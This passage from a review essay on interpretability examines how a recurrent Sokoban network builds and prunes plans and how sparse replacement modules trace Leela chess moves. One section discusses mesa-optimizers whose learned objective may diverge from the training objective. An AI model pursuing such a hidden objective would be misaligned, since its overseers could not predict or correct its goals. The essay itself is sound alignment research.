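| Tick 2 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Tick 3 | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Tick 4 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.66 | 1 |
| Settled | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 1 |
| Obstacle added, tick 1 | 0.68 | 0.76 | −1 | 0.92 | 1 |
| Tick 2 | 0.68 | −0.16 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Tick 3 | 0.22 | −0.16 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
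| Tick 4 | 0.22 | −0.39 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Settled | 0.07 | −0.47 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

In the open row, the path grows from both ends, and the two parts meet on square 3 at tick 3. The activations keep rising after that because each square gets support from both sides, and it takes about 25 ticks for all of them to come within 0.01 of their final values.

The obstacle first affects only its own square. One tick later, the value at square 2 turns negative. One tick after that, the value at square 1 falls from 0.68 to 0.22, and it later falls to about 0.07. The box's square ends up with a low value because the squares ahead of it have low values, and no step evaluates the route as a whole.

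That number can then affect which way the box goes. Suppose the box could also move down from square 1, where the down channel has an activation of 0.4. If the direction with the higher activation is selected, the plan is to go right while the row is open and down once the obstacle has had its effect.

### Abandoning a path

The same thing happens in the real network on a 20×20 level that the researchers built with a dead end. A path growing backward from the target reaches a junction. The kernels for going straight are stronger than those for turning, so the path continues straight, hits a wall, turns, and hits a second wall.

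At the second wall, the *o* gate of L2H9, a long-term channel for pushing right, becomes strongly negative. The forward extension kernels then pass the negative value along the path to the junction. The forward kernels do this because the path grew from the target, so its dead end is where the box's route would have started. As the activation at the junction weakens, the other branch becomes active and eventually joins the path growing from the box.

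To confirm that the negative values cause the retreat, the researchers replaced the negative activations around the second wall with positive ones of the same size. The network then kept the bad branch and planned a path straight through the wall.

They also repeated the test on cases from 512 levels in which a planned move had lost more than half its activation in one step, just after the activation at a neighbouring square had become negative. Making the neighbour positive kept the planned move from fading in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones. The second figure is low if negative values are supposed to explain the fading. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that negative values in short-term channels also serve other purposes, such as choosing between directions and avoiding pushes that would make the level unsolvable, and that they didn't filter those cases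 out. That may well be right, but they would need to filter them out to show it. For now, the evidence for pruning by negative values is strong in the long-term channels and mixed in the short-term ones.

### Choosing one direction and saving others for later

When a box has two equally good routes, the network has to pick one. The researchers built a level where a box can go right and then down, or down and then right. Both routes appeared in the path channels by the second tick, with similar activations on the box's square, but only one remained by the sixth tick.

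The kernels between short-term channels explain this. On average, each direction's channel has a positive connection to itself and negative connections to the other three at the same square. A direction with a small lead suppresses the others, which then suppress it less, so its lead grows. The researchers call this a winner-takes-all mechanism. Pushing down won in this level because its positive connection to itself is slightly stronger than pushing right's. When the researchers set the kernels between those two directions to zero, both routes stayed active.

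Such a mechanism would also explain why Bush and colleagues' own DRC(3,3) sometimes kept to its old route after they had opened a shorter one. Once a direction has won, it suppresses the competing directions, and a better route that appears later has to overcome that suppression.

When two boxes cross the same square, suppression would make the first box's move erase the second's. The long-term channels prevent this because they don't take part in the competition. If the plan pushes one box right from a square and later pushes another down from it, a long-term channel for pushing down stores the later move while the short-term channel for pushing right keeps the *j* gate of the short-term down channel close to zero. New content enters the cell state only as *i* × *j*, so almost none gets in. After the first push, the short-term right channel switches off, the *j* gate opens, and the later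 move passes into the short-term down channel.

### From the plan to a move

The network also has to turn its plan for the boxes into a plan for the agent. To push a box down, the agent must stand above it and move down, so a kernel copies the box-down channel L1H17 into the agent-down channel L1H18, shifted one square up. The agent-movement channels also have their own extension kernels, which fill in the path from the agent to the box.

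The network must then select the move that starts at the agent's current square. Each of the four grid-next-action channels gathers activation from the agent-movement channels, with an extra contribution at the agent's square and negative contributions from the other directions. Pooling spreads the winning move's activation over the whole board, and the final fully connected part uses it to choose the action.

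By the time the next-action channels become active, competition among the path channels has already determined which way each box should go, so this step only translates that choice into an action. That fits the near-perfect scores for editing the next-action channels.

### Strengthening the kernels on larger boards

An account of the weights should let us predict what will happen if someone changes them. The zig-zag levels and the level with the dead end offer tests. Extra thinking time doesn't get DRC(3,3) past 15×15 on the zig-zag levels, and the network solves the dead-end level at 20×20 but not at 30×30 or 40×40. On a large board, the researchers saw the activations in the path channels fade as the path got longer, and the plan died out after 10 to 15 squares.

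In the five-square model, the number 0.5 controls this fading. If it is 0.4 instead and the row is long, the activation halves with every square away from the target, leaving about a thousandth of it after ten squares. Multiplying 0.4 by 1.2 gives 0.48, and the activation then keeps three quarters of its size at each square, which leaves about 6% after ten. Multiplying 0.4 by 1.4 gives 0.56, which is above the critical value of 0.5, so small disturbances on a long row grow until they hit the limits.

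The researchers tried the same thing on the network, multiplying the kernels that update the hidden state by 1.2. It then solved zig-zag levels up to 25×25 and the dead-end level up to 40×40. The paper is inconsistent about the factor used for the 40×40 level. The main text gives 1.4, but according to an appendix, 1.2 worked, while 1.4 left the plan stuck in a loop and activations elsewhere on the board changing chaotically. The appendix is more detailed, and its version matches what we would expect from the simple model.

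Either way, a change suggested by the explanation let the network solve boards that it couldn't solve before, which mere damage would be unlikely to do. The result is weaker evidence for the explanation of particular kernels, because the researchers strengthened all the kernels that feed the hidden state, including many they haven't interpreted. Strengthening only the path-channel kernels worked less well, although their account suggests those are the ones that matter.

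### Other training runs

A circuit found in one network might be an accident of that network's training, so the researchers trained four more copies of DRC(3,3) from different random starting weights and looked for the same parts. They couldn't label another 384 channels by hand, so they wrote a program that labels a channel if its AUC for some future move is above 0.95. On the original network, the program found all four pooled next action channels, three of the four grid ones, and the box and agent channels with an F1 score of 73.7%.

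All four new networks had short-term path channels, two to five long-term path channels, and kernels that extend paths in both directions. Most also showed the winner-takes-all pattern. This is good evidence that training reliably produces these parts in this design. But the evidence comes from predictive scores and averaged kernels, so it doesn't show that the circuits match in every detail.

The researchers also followed the competition between directions through training. Let *s* be the average weight connecting a direction's channel to itself and *c* the average weight connecting it to the others. They calculated

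(*s* − *c*) / (|*s*| + |*c*|)

which equals +1 whenever *s* is positive and *c* is negative. It reached +1 after 19 million steps, less than 1% of the way through training. The measure ignores the size of the weights, so it would also be +1 for a competition too weak to matter. By the end of training, the average weights had grown to about 0.5 and 0.2 in size. The timing is at least compatible with the 2024 finding by Taufeeque and colleagues that most of the benefit from thinking time appeared in the first 70 million steps.

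We know less about other designs. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) applied Bush and colleagues' probes for the agent's moves to a different family of recurrent Sokoban networks, which also contain ConvLSTM layers. Its shallower model seemed to plan less within each update and to make up for it over the following steps, early enough to solve nearly as many levels. Plans that improve over several steps may therefore be common in recurrent Sokoban networks. Finding out whether the networks in this paper build their plans with extension kernels would require examining their weights, because probes can't show it.

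### What is still missing

Taufeeque and colleagues say that their account is partial. It has different kinds of gaps, and the simplest is the 21 channels without a label. The researchers are confident that these channels influence the agent's moves only through the short-term path channels, but some of their activations matter. The researchers call them heuristics, and the network appears to use them more on difficult levels.

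Simplifications account for another part. In much of the analysis, the researchers treat the previous cell state as a constant. When they replaced it with its average at the start of each step, performance fell by 21.3%. This is a substantial loss, though much smaller than the complete failure caused by doing the same to the hidden state or to the *i*, *j* or *o* gates.

The clean pictures of extension kernels are also averages over many kernels. The researchers also show the individual kernels for pushing down, and say that most don't have the ideal pattern. The irregular parts might cancel out when the contributions are added, or they might do something that the averages hide.

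I think the most important gap is in explaining the agent's behaviour itself, and the researchers list several examples. The agent sometimes makes a few pushes on one box, switches to another and comes back, which saves steps, but the account doesn't explain when it will switch. Moving the agent by one square or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle can change the plan for no visible reason. Paths also tend to grow towards boxes and targets within 10 to 15 squares, even though the extension kernels alone should spread them in every open direction.

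The account mostly explains how the network finds a route for one box. But boxes can block each other, so a player has to move them in the right order. The long-term channels let the network store two boxes' routes across one square, but the account doesn't explain how the network decides which box should go first. Knowing all the mechanisms described so far, someone could predict the shape of many routes but not which box the agent will push next.

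### Has the network learned a transition model?

A planner uses a transition model to predict what state an action will lead to. This network arguably contains one, because its extension kernels encode how each push changes a box's position and its stopping signals rule out some moves that the game doesn't allow. Richens and colleagues could extract a model from an agent's choices without knowing whether the agent used it, but this network demonstrably uses the extension kernels when it builds a path.

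There is a useful comparison with a network whose designers put a transition model in on purpose. *Value Iteration Networks* (2016) describes a design of the kind that Guez and colleagues tested against DRC(3,3). It copies value iteration, a standard planning algorithm that repeatedly computes

*V*(new)(*s*) = max over actions *a* of [ *R*(*s*, *a*) + γ Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *V*(old)(*s*′) ]

The value of a state *s* is the maximum, over the available actions, of the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. In the network, each action has its own channel, the kernel weights represent the discounted probabilities γ*P*, and a pooling step takes the maximum across channels. DRC(3,3), trained on reward alone, learned a similar arrangement, with a channel for each direction, kernels that shift activations by one square, and a competition instead of the maximum.

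The kernels in DRC(3,3) only partly resemble a transition model. In Sokoban, a full transition model would take an action and the full state, including the positions of the agent and all the boxes, and return the next state. DRC(3,3)'s kernels shift a single activation. Taufeeque and colleagues say that the network considers each box separately and has no unified representation of the state. The stopping signals they describe mostly concern what lies in the box's way, although pushing a box to the right also requires a free square on its left for the agent. The 2025 title refers to a transition model, but in the abstract of the conference version, Taufeeque and colleagues write that the kernels represent "part of a learned transition model", which seems about right.

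### Does it have a value function?

Path activations can be interpreted as a value function because their size affects which path the network chooses. The network drops branches with low or negative activations, and at each square it selects the direction with the strongest activation. Information about obstacles travels along the path to the point where the network makes the choice, as it does in value iteration.

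However, these activations seem to measure how firmly a path has connected, whereas a value should measure how good a plan is. The researchers demonstrated this by writing two unfinished routes into the network's starting state, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer route because its activation was stronger when it reached the target. When they left the long route three squares short and the short route two, the network chose the short one. It normally takes the shorter route only because paths grow at a steady rate, so the shorter one is finished first. The path activations don't account for length at all, even though the reward includes a penalty for every step.

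The activations also travel in both directions. In value iteration, information flows only from later states to earlier ones, because the reward still to come from a state doesn't depend on how the agent got there. In DRC(3,3), a square's activation also depends on the path leading up to it. The same number represents both that the plan goes through a square and how strong that plan is, so a researcher can't change the evaluation without changing the plan.

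The researchers' descriptions vary. The 2025 paper has "value function" in its title, though the text mostly calls the activations an analogue of one. In their conference slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues say they found "sort of a value function", and the abstract of the conference version doesn't use the term. The evidence supports calling the activations a signal of path strength that helps to choose between routes. A stronger claim would require testing a network trained with a different reward, for example an extra penalty for crossing certain squares. If the path activations were lower on routes through those squares, they would be tracking reward.

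### Is it a mesa-optimizer?

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score highly on an objective it represents explicitly. Training is an optimizer, since it searches for weights that earn more reward. If training produces a network that is itself an optimizer, that network is a mesa-optimizer and its objective is a mesa-objective.

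The worry is that the mesa-objective may differ from the objective used in training. Suppose an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to look for doors or for red things, and its behavior won't show which until it encounters a blue door.

Whether a system is an optimizer depends on how it works inside, not on how well it behaves. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle very well but isn't searching for a way to do so. Its designer did the searching. Analyzing a network's weights can therefore add to what we learn from its behaviour.

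The researchers called DRC(3,3) a mesa-optimizer before they had that analysis. *Pacing Outside the Box*, a post about the 2024 paper, based the claim on the network's behaviour, mainly the benefit from thinking time. A commenter asked what showed that the network wasn't using the time to extract more complicated features of the board, as a deeper network without recurrence might, which wouldn't count as search. The question was fair at the time, but the later work answers much of it by showing that the network uses extra ticks to lengthen paths, withdraw them and settle on alternatives. In the 2025 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues say that they have settled the question of whether mesa-optimizers that act in an environment exist, and that this network is one.

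Whether they're right depends on how strictly one reads the two halves of the definition. The first half requires search, and in their slides Taufeeque and colleagues still use the strict meaning from their 2024 paper, which is picking the best of many plans. DRC(3,3) can hold two routes for a box at once and drop one, which the 2024 probes had failed to show. But the two routes compete square by square, and nobody has shown the network comparing two complete solutions to a level.

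The second half requires an explicit objective, and the case for that is weaker. The network marks the targets and grows paths from them, so it arguably represents the goal of getting boxes onto targets. But it doesn't seem to have a function that takes a plan and returns a score. It settles on the route that connects first or most strongly, a rule that results from the kernels' weights.

The researchers treat this as a harmless difference between the network's goal and its training reward, since the reward favours short routes and the network favours routes that connect early. But the network could equally have the right goal and search for it imperfectly. If it had a separate scoring function, a researcher could check how that function scored the long route. Because the plan, search and score are all in the same activations, it isn't clear what evidence would distinguish the two explanations.

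A smaller network shows how little the definition can require when read loosely. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, a post about an early experiment that led to the Sokoban work, describes a recurrent convolutional network trained to mark the path between two points in 9×9 mazes and then run on a 33×33 maze. Judging from pictures of its output, the network gives dead ends a negative value and the two endpoints a positive one, and spreads both until only the path is left positive. These mazes have exactly one path between any two points, so there are never two solutions to compare. The post still calls the network "technically a learned optimizer" because it can connect any two points, but adds that its range of goals is too narrow for it to be much use in studying more capable optimizers.

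DRC(3,3) is a better candidate because its boxes often have several possible routes, and it sometimes has to give up one route for another. I'd call it a learned planning algorithm with some of the parts of an optimizer. It lacks the explicit objective that the strict definition requires, and Hubinger and colleagues' worry is about that objective.

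## Separating mixed units into features that can be traced

Taufeeque and colleagues could label most of DRC(3,3)'s channels one at a time because many of them respond to a single kind of planned move. Units in larger networks are rarely this specialized. One neuron or attention head in BT4 may take part in many unrelated computations, so a circuit drawn between neurons and heads would be hard to interpret. Researchers therefore train simpler substitutes for the network's layers, made of parts that are each meant to respond to one pattern, and trace the computation through those parts.

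### Why one neuron can mean several things

Suppose a layer has only two activations per square but has to record three facts: a rook attacks the square, a pinned piece stands on it, or a pawn can promote there. It can give each fact its own direction, with the three directions spread evenly around a circle:

- rook attack = (1, 0)
- pinned piece = (−0.5, 0.87)
- promotion = (−0.5, −0.87)

If only one fact holds, the dot product of the activations with that fact's direction is 1, and the dot products with the other two directions are −0.5. A later layer that ignores negative values can tell which fact holds. If two facts hold, the dot products with their directions are both 0.5, which the later layer can still detect. If all three hold, the three directions cancel out and the information is lost. The scheme therefore works only if few of the facts hold at once.

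Researchers call this superposition. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) describes it as a hypothesis about why individual neurons respond in unrelated contexts. In the example, the first activation is 1 for a rook attack, −0.5 for a pinned piece or a promotion, and 0.5 for a rook attack combined with either. You couldn't tell what that activation stands for by looking at it alone, although the layer as a whole stores the three facts clearly. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) describes the same problem in robot control networks, where the gripper's action is spread over several activations, each of which mixes several quantities.

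Attention heads may have this problem too. He, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected evidence for it in language models in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*. For example, some heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" also help with acronyms and copying, and an earlier attempt to interpret the heads of GPT-2 failed for more than 90% of them. A single operation can also be spread over several heads, as were about a quarter of the operations that He and colleagues separated. If Leela is similar, the heads that Jenner and colleagues found are useful places to look but may not be the natural parts of the computation.

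### Describing activations and approximating a layer

A sparse autoencoder looks for the separate directions. It takes a list of activations *x* and computes a longer list of feature activations *f*, most of them zero. It then tries to rebuild *x* by adding up one direction *d* for each active feature:

*x̂* = *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *b*

where *b* is a constant. Training minimizes the squared error between *x* and *x̂* plus a penalty on the total size of the feature activations. In the example with three facts, an autoencoder with three features could learn the three directions and show which facts hold on each square.

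The autoencoder's features describe the activations at one point in the network, as a large set of probes would, but nobody has to choose the concepts beforehand. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applied the method to a game-playing agent. It added a training term that made the features predict the agent's action scores, then compared the features with concepts such as which shape or bucket the agent selected. These features are related to the agent's choice, but the autoencoder can't show how the network computed the activations, because its input and target are the same activations.

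A transcoder can, at least approximately. In each transformer layer, a small fully connected network called an MLP follows the attention heads and transforms each square's activations separately. A transcoder takes the MLP's input *x* and learns to predict the MLP's output:

*z* = Top-*K*(*W*ᴇ*x* + *b*ᴇ)

*ŷ* = *W*ᴅ*z* + *b*ᴅ

Each row of the encoder matrix *W*ᴇ is a direction that one feature detects, and the matching column of the decoder matrix *W*ᴅ is what that feature adds to the output. Top-*K* keeps the *K* largest activations and sets the others to zero.

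Since each transcoder feature has a direction it detects and a direction it writes, we can calculate how features in different layers are connected. A transformer layer adds its output to a running total that later layers read. If an earlier feature has activation *z* and writes direction *d*, and a later feature detects direction *e*, the earlier one directly contributes *z*(*e* · *d*) to the later one, ignoring any rescaling in between. With *z* = 2 and *e* · *d* = 0.3, the contribution is 0.6. We can't trace connections through the MLP itself this simply, because *d* would affect thousands of neurons at once and switch some on or off. However, the transcoder is trained only to match the MLP's output, so it may calculate that output differently.

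### Low-rank sparse attention

Transcoders leave out attention, which is a serious omission in chess because so much depends on how pieces on different squares interact. He et al. designed low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa) to address this. It replaces a layer's few dozen attention heads with thousands of narrow ones and uses only the few most active at each position.

An ordinary head copies a whole list of numbers from one place to another. A Lorsa head copies a single number. Let *x*(*j*) be the activations at square *j*, and *A*(*i*, *j*) the attention that square *i* pays to square *j*. The head computes

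*v*(*j*) = *w*ᵥ · *x*(*j*)

*z*(*i*) = Σⱼ *A*(*i*, *j*) *v*(*j*)

and adds *z*(*i*) times a fixed direction *w*ₒ to the output at square *i*. It therefore detects one direction and writes one direction, like a transcoder feature, but it can detect on one square and write on another. The terms *A*(*i*, *j*)*v*(*j*) show exactly how much each square contributed to *z*(*i*).

He et al. found groups of these heads in Llama-3.1-8B that pass on the numbers in an addition problem. For 36 + 62, one head responds if the first number is between 27 and 43, another if its last digit is 4, 5 or 6, and a third if its last digit is 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 fits all three descriptions. Nikankin et al. found similar overlapping partial rules in language models' neurons.

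"Low-rank" applies only to what a head copies. The calculation of *A*, which determines where a head copies from, keeps its full width because He and colleagues found that narrower versions performed much worse. A Lorsa feature can therefore show that information about a bishop reached a certain square, but not why the two squares are connected, which depends on matrices that nobody has simplified.

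### Decomposing Leela

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues trained a transcoder and a Lorsa module for each of BT4's 15 layers. The training data was 800 million squares, the equivalent of 12.5 million boards, from rated human games on Lichess. They used another 100 million squares for analysis. Each module has 16,384 features, of which 30 are active on any square. The Lorsa modules keep smolgen, the component that adjusts Leela's attention using the whole board, and start from the query and key weights of Leela's heads.

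Chess has exact rules, so the researchers could use a program to test their descriptions of features. For each feature, they wrote a rule such as "active on an opposing knight" and measured the feature's precision and recall against that rule.

| What the feature is said to mark | Layer and type | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent's knight | 0, transcoder | 100% | 100% |
| Squares the player's own knight can reach | 5, Lorsa | 100% | 61.3% |
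| Squares an opposing rook covers along its rank | 0, Lorsa | 99.3% | 23.8% |
| Squares where the opposing queen threatens mate in one | 1, transcoder | 67.0% | 10.0% |
| Squares where the player's queen or rook could give checkmate | 13, transcoder | 64.5% | 75.2% |
| Starting square of the network's preferred move | 14, transcoder | 88.0% | 1.7% |

Lin and colleagues attribute the low recall figures to feature splitting, in which several features each represent part of one human concept. The rook feature, for example, might respond only to certain kinds of rook coverage, while other features respond to the rest. This is plausible, but it means the labels are incomplete. Someone who knew only that the feature marks rook coverage would expect it to be active on every square a rook covers, and would be wrong about roughly three quarters of them. Labels can also go beyond what the rules test.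 The rule for the "checkmate" feature in layer 13 checks only whether the queen or rook could give check.

The researchers checked 21 of the nearly 500,000 features in this way. For a broader comparison, three chess players, two rated above 2000 and one above 1000, scored features from 1 to 5 for how consistent their activations looked. Transcoder features averaged 4.15, Lorsa features 3.73 and the MLP's own neurons 2.05. The players didn't know which type they were judging. Seeing the squares that Lorsa features copied from would have made those features easier to interpret, but the players weren't shown them. The transcoder features are clearly easier to interpret than neurons, but the scores don't show whether these features matter to Leela's choice of move.

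### Building a pathway for one move

With 30 features active on each of 64 squares in each of 30 modules, a board position produces 57,600 active features. Lin and colleagues reduce these to what they call a "reasoning pathway" for a chosen move.

1. Remove one feature's contribution from the running total, let the rest of Leela compute as usual, and record the change in the move's probability.
2. Repeat this for the other active features and keep those with the largest effects, which in their main example means the top 200.
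3. For each pair of remaining features in different layers, remove the earlier one and record the percentage change in the later one's activation.
4. Draw an arrow between them if the change is more than 10%.

The calculation runs through the original network and uses the replacements only for the directions to remove, so an arrow is evidence about Leela itself and not just about a model of it. But removing features one at a time can miss information that the network stores in several places, just as patching a single square can.

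The researchers also checked that the size of the edit wasn't distorting the results. They varied the edits from subtracting twice a feature's contribution to adding twice that contribution. The change in the top move's probability was nearly proportional to the edit, with an average absolute correlation of 0.96.

### A missed checkmate

In the main example, White can checkmate immediately with Qxh7+, a queen capture of the pawn on h7. BT4 rarely misses a mate in one, but here it gives the mating move a probability of only 28.8%. Its top move is fxg7+, a pawn capture on g7, at 35.8%, and it gives 26.1% to another queen capture, Qxd7.

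The mate works because White's bishop on d3 protects the queen on h7. Three Lorsa features, in layers 1, 7 and 8, copy information about the bishop from d3 to h7. When the researchers blocked this connection in all three, the probability of the mating move fell only from 28.75% to 23.35%. When they subtracted twice the features' contributions, it fell to 0.7%.

Lin and colleagues conclude that the network spreads the information over several layers, so other features make up for the ones removed. The three features do write in similar directions, with cosine similarities of 0.82 to 0.97, compared with 0.17 for random features. Subtracting too much along these directions would therefore cancel what other features wrote there. But it could equally push the activations to values that represent the opposite, that no bishop protects h7. The larger drop shows that the network is sensitive to this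 direction, but the smaller drop better measures how much it depends on these three features.

The mate also works because a black knight on g7 blocks Black's rook on f7 from capturing the queen on h7. A Lorsa feature that marks squares covered by an opposing rook is active on g7 but not on h7. When the researchers copied its activation to h7, as if the rook defended that square, the probability of the mate fell to 9.32%. Several later features at h7 that concern queen attacks switched off completely, and the activation of a feature labelled as marking a checkmate square fell by 31.5%.

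This is the most convincing of the interventions because the feature's label predicted which way the probability would move and which kinds of later features would change. Copying an unrelated feature to h7 at the same strength would be a useful control, showing how much any unexpected activation there disturbs the mate.

The reason for the network's mistake is harder to establish. White has a pawn on g2, which plays no part in the mate. If the researchers took it off the board, the probability of Qxh7+ rose to 91.7%. Leaving the pawn on the board but removing the feature that detects it had almost the same effect:

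| Move | Score and probability, original | Score and probability, pawn feature removed |
|---|---|---|
| Qxh7+ | 2.04 / 28.8% | 3.53 / 90.6% |
| fxg7+ | 2.26 / 35.8% | −0.79 / 1.2% |
| Qxd7 | 1.95 / 26.1% | −2.24 / 0.3% |

Lin and colleagues trace this to the network giving too much weight to defence. The g2 pawn protects White's queen on h3. Removing the pawn feature weakened a later feature for queen exchanges by 37%, and the strength of that later feature correlates with whether the queen is protected (0.52). They suggest that the network treats the queen as safe where it is and so is less likely to move it. A feature for threatened checks also moved from g2 to g7, which would make the pawn capture on g7 look riskier.

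Their tests of these steps had small effects. Subtracting twice the queen-exchange feature's contribution raised the mate's probability by 3.62 percentage points, and copying the threat feature to g7 lowered the probability of fxg7+ by about 3 points. Removing the pawn feature raised the mate's probability by about 62 points, so most of the route from the pawn to the decision is still unexplained. The mate's probability rose both because its own score increased and because the scores of two rival moves fell. If its score had stayed at 2.04 while the rivals' scores fell as they did, its probability would still have reached about 72%. The pawn feature's role in causing the mistake is well established, but "exaggerated concern with defence" is only one interpretation of how it does so.

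### Do different moves have separate pathways?

Cruz's results left open whether Leela compares lines of play internally or only in the final step that turns scores into probabilities. Lin and colleagues provide some evidence by comparing the pathways for the network's two favourite moves. They take the 100 most influential features for each move and calculate

overlap = features in both sets / features in either set

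If the sets share 13 features, the overlap is 13/187, or about 7%, which is close to the average of 7.05% over ordinary positions. Random sets would overlap by 0.17%. The average was 8.39% when the two moves had nearly equal probabilities and 13.7% when both moves started from the same square.

The researchers also measured how much removing a feature changes later ones. In positions where the network was confident, the average effect was 67.1% within a pathway (cohesion) and 1.8% between pathways (coupling). They conclude that the network works out its candidate moves in parallel. But they count a position as confident if the probabilities of the two moves differ by at least 0.8, so the second move can have a probability of at most 10%. Such positions are a poor test of whether the network compares serious candidates. Close decisions are a better test, and in those, effects were also stronger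 within pathways than between them. Together with the low overlap, this suggests that the network compares moves mainly in the final step, although a few influential shared features could still do some of the comparison earlier.

Influential features also become more concentrated on the move's starting and target squares in later layers, and these squares account for nearly all the measured effect in the last layer. That final result is almost inevitable because Leela's output formula uses only those two squares, so the gradual increase in earlier layers is more informative.

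One of the additional cases has the same combination as Jenner and colleagues' example, with a knight sacrificed on g6 and a rook giving mate on h4. The pathway contains a group of rook-attack features at h4, and a Lorsa feature in layer 14 carries information from there back to g6. This suggests that, at least in BT4, the activations at h4 represent the rook's future attack and not only whether the square is free. The pathway doesn't show how the network singled out h4 from the squares the rook could reach.

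### How much the replacements leave out

A pathway can contain only what the replacement modules capture. Lin and colleagues report that every module explains more than 60% of the variation in the output it imitates, and that the average size of its error is below 30% of the average size of the output. The Lorsa modules do worst in the middle layers. This matters because patching showed the strongest signs of look-ahead in the middle layers of Jenner and colleagues' T82, and BT4 may be similar. The pathways could omit computation that the Lorsa modules reproduce badly, and they would not show that anything was missing.

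These figures also describe each module separately. Replacing all 30 at once would give later modules slightly wrong inputs from earlier ones, and the errors could grow. Playing games with the fully replaced network would show how much of Leela's skill remains.

The paper lists other limits. It studies only one network, some features have no clear meaning, and people have to label the features because language models aren't yet reliable at it. It also reports that many features are easier to interpret within a pathway than alone. This carries a risk, because someone who already knows the tactic in a position may choose the label that fits the explanation they expect. The rule-based tests are a good protection against this, and extending them to every feature in a published pathway would make the account much stronger.

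### Starting a trace from a probe

Lin and colleagues work backwards from a move. A researcher who has found a plan with a probe may want to work backwards from the plan instead, to find what made it appear. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) developed a method for this called concept-targeted attribution.

Work on language models usually traces features to the score of the next word. Palit and colleagues trace them to a probe's score instead,

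*S* = *θ* · *x*

where *θ* is the probe's direction and *x* the running total of activations at one layer. Earlier features contributed to that total, so the score splits into their contributions. A feature with activation *z* that writes direction *d* directly contributes *z*(*θ* · *d*). To follow less direct routes, the researchers freeze the attention patterns and the other nonlinear parts of the network at their values for the current input. Everything in between is then linear, and the contributions can be added up.

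They use cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to the MLP outputs of several later layers as well as their own. If *z*(*l*) holds the feature activations in layer *l*, the prediction for layer *m* is

*ŷ*(*m*) = *W*(1→*m*) *z*(1) + *W*(2→*m*) *z*(2) + … + *W*(*m*→*m*) *z*(*m*) + *b*(*m*)

This avoids finding the same feature again in each layer that passes it on. *Chessformer* uses the same kind of model to look for features such as forks and pins in Maia-3, which learned to imitate human players.

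A probe may work well in a late layer that only carries information computed earlier, so Palit and colleagues start from the layer where the probe's average score rises fastest.

Researchers tested the method on two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, with probes for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness. For each prompt, they traced the probe's score and the next word's score in separate graphs, then removed features that appeared in only one of them. For toxicity in Gemma, removing the features specific to the probe cut the probe's score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next word. Removing the features specific to the next word changed that word every time and left the probe's score at 101.8.

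The separation was less clean elsewhere. In Gemma, removing the truthfulness probe's own features reduced the truthfulness score by less than a third and changed the next word in 25% of cases. In Llama, removing them had almost no effect on the score.

Tracing a probe can also reveal that it responds to something other than what its label describes. One feature appeared in the graphs of 71 reasoning prompts and in none of the graphs of the contrast prompts, which asked for memorized facts. But the feature responded to comparisons such as "formal or casual", a common form of question in the reasoning dataset. A Sokoban probe for push directions could similarly rely on a wall pattern that usually accompanies a push to the left, and a trace might reveal this.

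Nobody should expect to apply the method to a policy network without further work. For Leela, the parts exist but don't fit together. Lin and colleagues trained their replacements on BT4, while Jenner and colleagues trained their look-ahead probe on T82. That probe also compares two squares, so it has no fixed direction *θ*. If *U* and *V* are its two matrices, holding the activations *h*(*t*) at the first move's target square constant gives the direction

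*θ* = *U*ᵀ*V* *h*(*t*)

for the other square. A second trace would then have to explain *h*(*t*). Freezing attention is a further problem, because in chess much of what needs explaining is why information moves between particular squares.

For DRC(3,3), a researcher would need replacements for convolutional gates that multiply each other, and a graph that follows features from tick to tick. Tracing the channels themselves may be simpler, since many already have clear labels. In either network, Palit and colleagues' results are a reason to trace forwards from the probe as well as backwards. Otherwise, a researcher may explain in detail how a plan becomes readable to the probe without finding the features that determine the move.

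### Training a network whose weights are easier to read

Another approach is to change the network's design so that it needs no substitute. A bilinear layer multiplies two linear functions of the input together and has no other nonlinear step. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (2024) showed on image classifiers and language models that researchers can break such layers into meaningful parts using only the weights.

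The mathematics is simple. Every output of the layer is a sum of products of pairs of inputs, and any such sum can be rewritten as a weighted sum of squares,

output = λ₁(*f*₁ · *x*)² + λ₂(*f*₂ · *x*)² + …

where the directions *f* are at right angles to each other. A positive λ means that the pattern *f* raises the output, and a negative one means that it lowers it. For example,

*x*₁*x*₂ = ¼(*x*₁ + *x*₂)² − ¼(*x*₁ − *x*₂)²

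so a unit that multiplies two inputs responds to their sum and subtracts a response to their difference.

Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg (2024), in *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability*, extended this to convolutional policies trained by reinforcement learning. Their network, Bimpala, is a bilinear version of the standard IMPALA design. It performed as well as a similar conventional network, and occasionally better, on the easy levels of four video games.

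Oozeer and colleagues then studied how Bimpala detects cheese in a maze. They trained a probe on 2,000 mazes with the cheese at one position and 2,000 without cheese, and in many layers it scored about 99% or better. They split the probe's weights into components and used the largest, which accounts for 30% of the variation in the weights, to break down the layer before it. Two of the resulting patterns together form a cheese detector. One has a positive weight and responds most strongly at the cheese but also to other parts of the maze, and the other has a negative weight and cancels much of this extra response. However, the training data contained no mazes with the cheese elsewhere, so the probe's score doesn't show that it detects cheese only at that position.

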